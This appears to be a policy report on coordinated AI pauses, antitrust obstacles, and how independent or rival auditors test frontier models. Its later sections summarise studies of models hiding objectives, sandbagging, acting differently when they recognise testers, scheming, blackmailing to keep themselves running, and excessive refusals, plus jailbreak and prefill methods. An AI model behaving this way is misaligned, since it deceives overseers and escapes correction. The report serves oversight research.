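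Measuring how much computing power a company uses is most useful to someone who can also read the company's logs and question its staff, probably an independent inspector rather than a rival company.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) summarises the scheme and assesses it under American antitrust law.

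The scheme starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer stops training and deploying that model, halts work on similar ones and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. The dangerous capability is then investigated and precautions are put in place, and work resumes only once the developers meet certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which differ in what binds the companies.

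| Version | What binds the companies | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission outside tests, tell the other parties about failures, and pause | High; a court may condemn it without weighing its benefits |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose report of any company's failure makes the others pause too | Lower, but still considerable |
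| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for companies that comply |

In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies that they had voluntarily promised to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would stop development at a "critical" level of risk or capability if they lacked adequate safeguards. Sanders thought it was time to pause, but the companies decide for themselves whether their conditions have been met. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had just declared one model to be at its critical threshold and locked it down, but had no interest in an extended pause.

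The mutual auditor comes closest to what the formula requires, since one body would monitor every company and could raise the alarm without showing any company its rivals' secrets. But an auditor that only tests the models it receives can't catch a company that withholds one, so it would also need to inspect the companies themselves.

### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining the justification. Rivals who promise each other not to develop or release products are, on the face of it, restricting output.

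A court might still apply the rule of reason. Judges sometimes do so when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry couldn't offer its product without some cooperation, as with sports leagues, whose teams must agree on the rules of the game. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for that approach.

A court may not count safety as a benefit of an agreement to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to the safety argument for frontier AI, because its risks are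 catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

Felstead also points out that the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause hold are the same things a plaintiff would use to prove that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding would be legally safer for the companies, but it would also be easier for them to break.

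European law also bans such agreements by default. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a pause fits that description. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that they restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it. Companies could argue that preventing a catastrophe qualifies. The EU's regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, offers them little help, because it includes a quicker launch of new products among the expected benefits of cooperation.

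Existing exceptions in American antitrust law suit joint testing better than a joint pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that safety work could qualify, since the act covers prototype testing and exchanges of research information. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects exchanges about cyber threats, so it might cover a warning that a model can break into computer systems, but it is very unlikely to cover a promise to stop training that model. Musk's cross-lab tests therefore carry much less legal risk than Amodei's limits on the rate of progress, although tests of unreleased models might still raise legal concerns.

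There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and later opened an inquiry into replacing them. The American Action Forum notes that the agencies advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law in the meantime. In a comment to the agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics repeated the concern that this uncertainty discourages joint safety work.

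### What government backing would change

A law requiring a pause would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that stop work to comply with a law are not conspiring. Congress could also amend the research act to allow pauses with narrow safety triggers and a time limit.

Weaker forms of government backing give companies less protection. A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review, which states the department's view of a particular plan. A favourable review would be reassuring, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Hammond prefers an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate at the government's request with some protection from antitrust suits. His consortium would fund an independent body to test models, monitor their internal use and enforce coordinated delays. AP's *Lawsuit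 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On its face, such a waiver would let the companies discuss a pause but would not make it lawful to carry one out.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued six days after Amodei published his essay. They argue that he and the other leaders who endorsed it on the same day had formed an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Public endorsements of a general idea seem far from a binding pact, but they were enough to prompt a lawsuit.

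Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The government has not been encouraging. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could keep out newcomers. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules for everyone under an antitrust waiver.

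In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust specialists surveyed opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives and should be regulated in advance.

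The suspicion is reasonable, since a real safety pause and a cartel can look similar from outside. An independent auditor with the power to say when a pause should end would help to tell them apart. The companies would also need such an auditor to trust each other.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, a phrase that the subscribers' lawyers now cite as an early sign of coordination. The letter reads more naturally as a description of a prisoner's dilemma by people who are in it and want the government's help getting out.

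The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, and the letter did not call for an immediate pause. Many signatories expect progress to remain very fast. Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. He wanted to use the extra time from a slowdown partly to build up independent auditing of AI companies and give the auditors practice.

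### Limits measured by perplexity

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies decide when to stop by adopting common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

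Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability *p* to the fragment of text that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. That loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

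A number like this is easy to compute and harder to argue about than a word like "dangerous". The weakness is that each company would measure itself. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in Altman and Brockman's essay. Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*.

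Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples, which compare loss with an index Anthropic uses to summarise a model's abilities.

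| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its score by changing the training mix or the format of the test. And if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

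Because each company uses its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. An evaluator with access to every company's pretrained models could compare the losses directly by testing the models on the same secret text. This test would still leave out reinforcement learning, so Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two would be especially hard to check from outside the company.

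The legal status of such limits is unclear. Kaplan describes companies adopting them individually, which sounds like voluntary pausing. But if each company adopts the same limit because it expects the others to, a plaintiff will argue that they have agreed to it.

### If China doesn't pause

A common objection is that any pause by American companies would be futile, because Chinese companies would carry on and overtake them. In the formula, a competitor that doesn't pause lowers R, the value of the pause to the companies that keep it. If R fell from 3 to 2, with T = 5 and d = 0.9, the required chance of detection would rise from 11% to 33%. If R fell to 1, companies would gain nothing by pausing.

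Anthropic accepts much of this. In an essay that Felstead discusses, it said a meaningful pause needs well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. It warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" at present.

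The replies mostly defend slowing down rather than stopping completely. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may make development much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. In his second essay on pacing, reviewed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He backs three bills in Congress for that purpose.

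How much this helps depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese progress continues at a steady rate. A complete halt would use up the lead in nine months, and slowing to half the Chinese rate would use it up in 18. If Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer. The objection is therefore strong against an open-ended halt by American companies alone, but much weaker against a delay of a few months to investigate a dangerous model.

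Hammond would deal with China only after the American companies have solved the problem among themselves. That order makes sense if the leading American companies are closer to one another than to any Chinese competitor, because each has more to fear in the short run from an American rival cheating. If an inspection system worked among them, negotiators could also offer it to other countries, although Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept inspectors chosen by their American rivals.

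## Experiments on access and independence

Anyone who inspects an AI company, during a pause or before a release, needs a reason to report honestly and enough access to find problems. Researchers have studied these separately. The best experiment on honest reporting took place in Indian factories, while the experiments on access mostly use language models in which researchers have hidden a flaw.

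### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire an outside firm to audit them every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform of this system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

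The audits under the old rules were very inaccurate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so many auditors probably skipped some of them. Auditors reported airborne particle levels within the legal limit at 93% of plants, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutant at the same places, they found 59% of plants over the limit.

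Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. The college engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

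The trial also provides real figures to compare with the invented ones in the Bayes' rule example, where an anxious auditor flagged 30% of flawed models and a neutral tester flagged 80%. Across all pollutants, for every 100 violations that the re-checks found, auditors reported about 35 under the old rules and about 86 under the new ones.

More honest reports led to somewhat cleaner factories. Average pollution in the reformed group fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Those plants risked the most severe punishment, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely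 dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

AI evaluators who can only publish their findings have no such regulator to act on them. An unfavorable report might still embarrass a company into fixing a problem, but the Gujarat trial provides no evidence that embarrassment alone would be enough.

The trial also cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, who paid them, how much they were paid and whether their readings were re-checked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors can still win business by being lenient if factories choose them, whoever pays the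 fee, and a factory can bribe even an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings. A common fund for AI evaluation would therefore probably achieve little if each company still chose its own evaluator and nobody checked the results.

### Whether a second tester gets the same answer

The re-checks worked because two teams that measure the same chimney by the same method should get about the same number. Tests of AI models are less settled. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit tools of the trade* how much a result can depend on the set-up. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario for a second model, the target. A panel of other models then scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

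Slater's team tested whether giving the auditor extra background changed the scores. The clearest results were for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution. When the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When the auditor could instead read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Showing the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark produced most of this rise. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on flattery of the user or compliance with harmful requests, and each combination had only about 20 runs.

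Two honest testers could therefore give the same model very different scores, and a company disputing a rival's complaint might find a set-up in which the problem nearly disappears. A useful re-check would have to repeat the original set-up exactly or average the results from many set-ups. Background information from inside a company may well help an auditor, but a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

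### What white-box access adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the early case for deeper access in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Most outside tests are still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

The usual way to measure the value of access is an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an influential example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One failure among four teams is too little evidence to separate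 the effect of access from that of skill or luck, and the experiment can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team classified one model in five correctly at first, and two in five after the team received more access.

*AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the investigator to avoid the shortage of fresh players. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

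The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. One writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. Another has the model write the user's next message, and the third has it continue raw text outside the chat format. A helper model generated a wide range of prompts for each tool. The same methods were no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

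White-box tools helped less. On the quarter of the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. The agent spent its time on these false leads and succeeded in only 22% of its attempts. For the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

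Tests with planted flaws may even overstate how well white-box tools work, because the training that creates the flaws can leave traces that are easy to read. This happened in an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), where white-box tools did unrealistically well on one of the secret-keeping models. The advantage went away after the team mixed ordinary conversations into the training. In the final version, white-box tools still helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but dictating the start of the model's answer worked better, succeeding more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings.

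White-box tools should be most useful when a model misleads the people questioning it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small models, each trained to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, age and other details. A third of the models learned to explain their rule honestly, a third had no training in explaining it, and a third learned to give a false rule confidently. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right.

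| How the model explains itself | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| No training in explaining | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Falsely | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best when it was honest. When it was dishonest, its explanation made the predictions slightly worse, while the best white-box tool, which traces the parts of the input that drove the decision, improved them by almost four points. That tool's gain was about ten points when the agent had seen only three decisions. Most of the other white-box tools added almost nothing. The models and their rules were much simpler than those at the frontier, but a tool that works poorly on a simple rule is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

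Results on behaviour that nobody planted are weaker still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from models answering ordinary prompts and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three white-box tools that had helped in earlier auditing games did not improve its predictions. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked the two. But the agent could only read the models' internal activity, so a tester allowed to alter it might learn more. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, cites this work and describes how to make such tools useful to AI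 auditors as an open problem.

On this evidence, rival companies testing through an API would lose less from the lack of white-box access than the 2024 argument implied, at least with present tools. They might still lack the best black-box methods, since Cywiński and colleagues count some of these, such as sampling from a half-written user message, as non-standard API features. Giving testers these features would place little burden on a company and reveal much less than giving them access to the model's internals.

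Safeguards can also hinder outsiders who use models as research tools. Slater and colleagues first chose a Claude model as their judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open models. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of the audits they tried to run with GPT-5.6. The *AuditBench* team, which includes Anthropic staff, was able to create its flawed models using a version of Claude trained only to be helpful. Cross-lab testers would presumably have similar versions of their own models, while independent evaluators would have to ask for them.

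These benchmarks let an auditor read a model's internal activity, but they don't include incident reports or staff who remember what went wrong in training, so they don't test the kind of access Amodei has offered. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Chiodo thinks a million documents would be as useless to an auditor as none. The *AuditBench* agent had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, since it often had the right evidence but did not understand it. Someone who knew how the company had trained the model could have explained it. The disappointing results for white-box tools are therefore weak evidence against embedded evaluators.

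### Testers whom the model recognises

One flaw planted in *AuditBench* was a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that commercial models already respond differently depending on who is asking, although nobody seems to have trained them to.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, tested two Claude models with 280 user identities. Seventy were well-known people in AI, and another 70 were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and invented members of the public. The models saw each user's name, email address and a short description of their work, much as they might when a customer uses Anthropic's coding assistant. They then did four tasks in which the user's identity should not matter: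 predicting their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating their chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to requests that might or might not be harmful.

The average effects were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem, with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users. It also marked their answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer's name has some influence by itself.

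Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. The model reasoned before answering 19% of borderline requests from ordinary users, but 51% of those that appeared to come from Demis Hassabis.

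The pattern extends beyond Claude. In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered confidence in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When the researchers repeated the full study on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the second-largest overall shift. The same person ranked 37th with Claude, so testers can't predict from one model which names will affect another.

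This problem affects every kind of tester in the dispute, because safety researchers at rival companies, those at independent evaluators and the maker's own staff all have the sort of name or email address that produced the largest shifts. They can all address it fairly easily by running each test under several identities, including ordinary invented ones, and comparing the results. Hiding an identity is harder during a long task, because the model may find the tester's name in a file or infer it from the writing style.

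So far the effects look mild. Models outright refused well-known people in AI about as often as anyone else. In a pilot, the researchers also saw no effect on more clear-cut questions, such as whether a transcript showed reward hacking. The researchers mostly measured what models said about themselves or how models handled a fixed prompt, so it remains unclear whether a model would hide a dangerous ability from a tester it recognised.

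### Models that know they are being tested

As a rough measure of evaluation awareness, the Transluce team also counted how many of each model's reasoning traces contained a mention of a possible test. For one older Chinese model, the rate was 31% when the user appeared to be Askell. It was under 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models in the comparison, yet the user's identity still changed their behaviour. The lower rate may reflect less awareness of tests or just fewer mentions of them.

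The second possibility is worse for an evaluator, because a model that doesn't write down its suspicion leaves a transcript that gives no reason to distrust the result. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. Anthropic is also cautious about bad results, since even a striking failure in an artificial scenario may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.

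Access from inside the company would help here. Transluce could see only summaries of the reasoning of its two main Claude models, while an evaluator inside Anthropic could in principle read the full version. Chiodo would also sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed, which in practice means reading records of real use. Steinhardt objects that sampling finds problems only after they have occurred. Sampling is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release, but it would still show whether a model behaves as well with customers as it did in its tests.

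### The missing comparison

None of these studies had a rival company and an outside evaluator test the same model. Duflo's team changed auditors' incentives but did not use competitors as auditors. The auditing games vary the players' tools, but the players have no commercial stake in the result.

A company could directly compare industry and independent testers by preparing many versions of a model, some with a planted flaw and some without, and assigning them at random to teams from rival companies and from independent evaluators. Half of each group would get only an API, and the other half would also get access to the company's records and staff. Counting both the flaws found and the false alarms would provide measured rates to replace the invented ones in the Bayes' rule example. Reliably distinguishing testers who find 80% of flaws from testers who find 50% would require about 40 flawed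 models per group, which is most of the *AuditBench* collection.

Even then, the teams would know that no product launch or contract depended on the result, so they would have little reason to exaggerate problems or be lenient. To study those motives, researchers would have to include flawed models in real reviews without telling the testers which ones were flawed, much as the engineers in Gujarat visited factories unannounced.

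## What companies found when they tested their own and each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, the closest thing so far to such a trial. Nobody had planted any flaws and no outside evaluator took part, so the exercise can't show which kind of tester is better. But it shows what two rivals chose to look for and how they treated each other when they found problems.

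### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All six models were already on sale. Each company also ran the tests on its own models, which gave readers a baseline and would have made it awkward for either company to exaggerate a fault that its own models shared.

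According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. These safeguards typically include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Testing with the filters on shows how well the whole product resists misuse but reveals little about the model itself.

One of OpenAI's main results came from testing how often the models invented facts when asked about real people and obscure facts without web search. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but both also made up more facts. On the questions about obscure facts, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

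Which company scores higher depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose two models are each given 100 questions and get half of their answers right, but one answers 30 questions and the other answers 90. The cautious model gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the bold one gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, the bold model wins by 22.5 to 7.5. If a wrong answer loses two points, the cautious model wins with −15 against −45. A rival could have embarrassed Anthropic through its choice of scoring rule, without falsifying anything, but OpenAI reported both the refusals and the errors.

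OpenAI showed similar restraint over jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguising each question in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to harmful questions rephrased in the past tense, as if they were about history. But after reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures and did so more often with Claude. A hostile rival might have published the raw scores without this correction.

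OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 scenarios developed with Apollo Research, running each one 100 times. The scenarios tempt a model to break a promise, sabotage a measurement or claim to have finished an impossible task. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies overall. However, OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In its written reasoning, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often seemed to avoid such language while doing the same thing.

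Anthropic concentrated on long conversations and simulated work. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes its methods and results. Agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers also hand-wrote scenarios in which a model could do something harmful, such as leak documents or blackmail someone to keep itself running.

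GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with a simulated user who wanted help with making drugs, developing bioweapons or planning a terrorist attack. It often took little more than a direct request to get their help. Every model would attempt blackmail if the scenario gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity. o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% in extreme edge cases, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

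Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found that both companies' models flattered users to some degree, with the exception of o3. In the worst cases, a model at first resisted a simulated user's delusions and then began to endorse them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it tested.

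### How much the exercise proves

Neither company behaved like the hostile rival in the Bayes' rule example. Anthropic was blunt about misuse but ranked a competitor's model above its own, and OpenAI corrected a grader that had favoured its own models. This is encouraging, but the stakes were low. The reports came out on 27 August, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, so a harsh finding about o3 or GPT-4o could no longer delay a launch. Two companies that tested each other's unreleased models every few months would have a stronger incentive to exaggerate and more reason to fear retaliation.

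The testers also chose their own methods, which did not suit both companies' models equally. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results. Most of its tests used a text format that departs from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the opening words of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outsiders do. This technique worked very well for Cywiński and colleagues when they looked for secrets hidden in models.

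OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which takes priority over anything the user types. In a test where users tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away the answer, adding this message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. OpenAI left the message out when comparing its models with Claude, which had no equivalent. This made the comparison fairer to Claude but less like the way businesses would use OpenAI's models.

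OpenAI's report discusses what the company had learned from Anthropic's tests, so the two companies must have exchanged results before publishing. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes like the grader's. It also lets each company ask for gentler wording, and readers can't tell whether either did.

It is hard to tell how the testing affected the models. OpenAI said GPT-5 did better on flattery, invented facts and misuse, but it was already working on all of these, and it described Anthropic's findings mostly as confirmation of its priorities. It valued some of Anthropic's less conventional tests, such as those for whistleblowing, and recommended that Anthropic pay attention to Claude's refusals. Anthropic released its testing materials for others to use and later published Petri, the auditing tool that Slater's team used. The exercise probably improved the tests more than the models. OpenAI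 also thought the process needed more standardisation and said independent evaluators were particularly useful for this.

### The repeat that didn't happen

The two companies have not published a second exercise, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to a deal for one. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

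Even if they had signed, the deal would have fallen short of Musk's plan, which depends on early access. The guarantee about data would have made copying harder, but depending on how the contract defined data, it might also have left a tester without the transcripts needed to support a complaint.

Nobody has explained publicly why the deal lapsed. Ehsan suggests that liability was one obstacle. Musk said a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. He presumably meant this as an advantage, since it would give the warning some force, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer that rivals never issue one. The company that volunteers first takes on the legal risk while its competitors avoid it, so Ehsan expects cross-lab testing to become stable only if a rule requires every company to do it.

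This argument seems right, but it applies to more than rivals. A warning from an embedded evaluator or a bad result from the company's own tests would create the same written record.

Companies can test competitors' models without an agreement once those models are on sale. In summer 2026 Anthropic tested its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in simulations of harmful behaviour by AI agents. An agreement adds access that ordinary customers can't buy, such as relaxed safeguards or a look at a model before release.

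OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the effort to cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane was talking about safety in general, not about the companies testing each other's models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have since put more effort into a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight.

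### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about models, but not the models themselves. They signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
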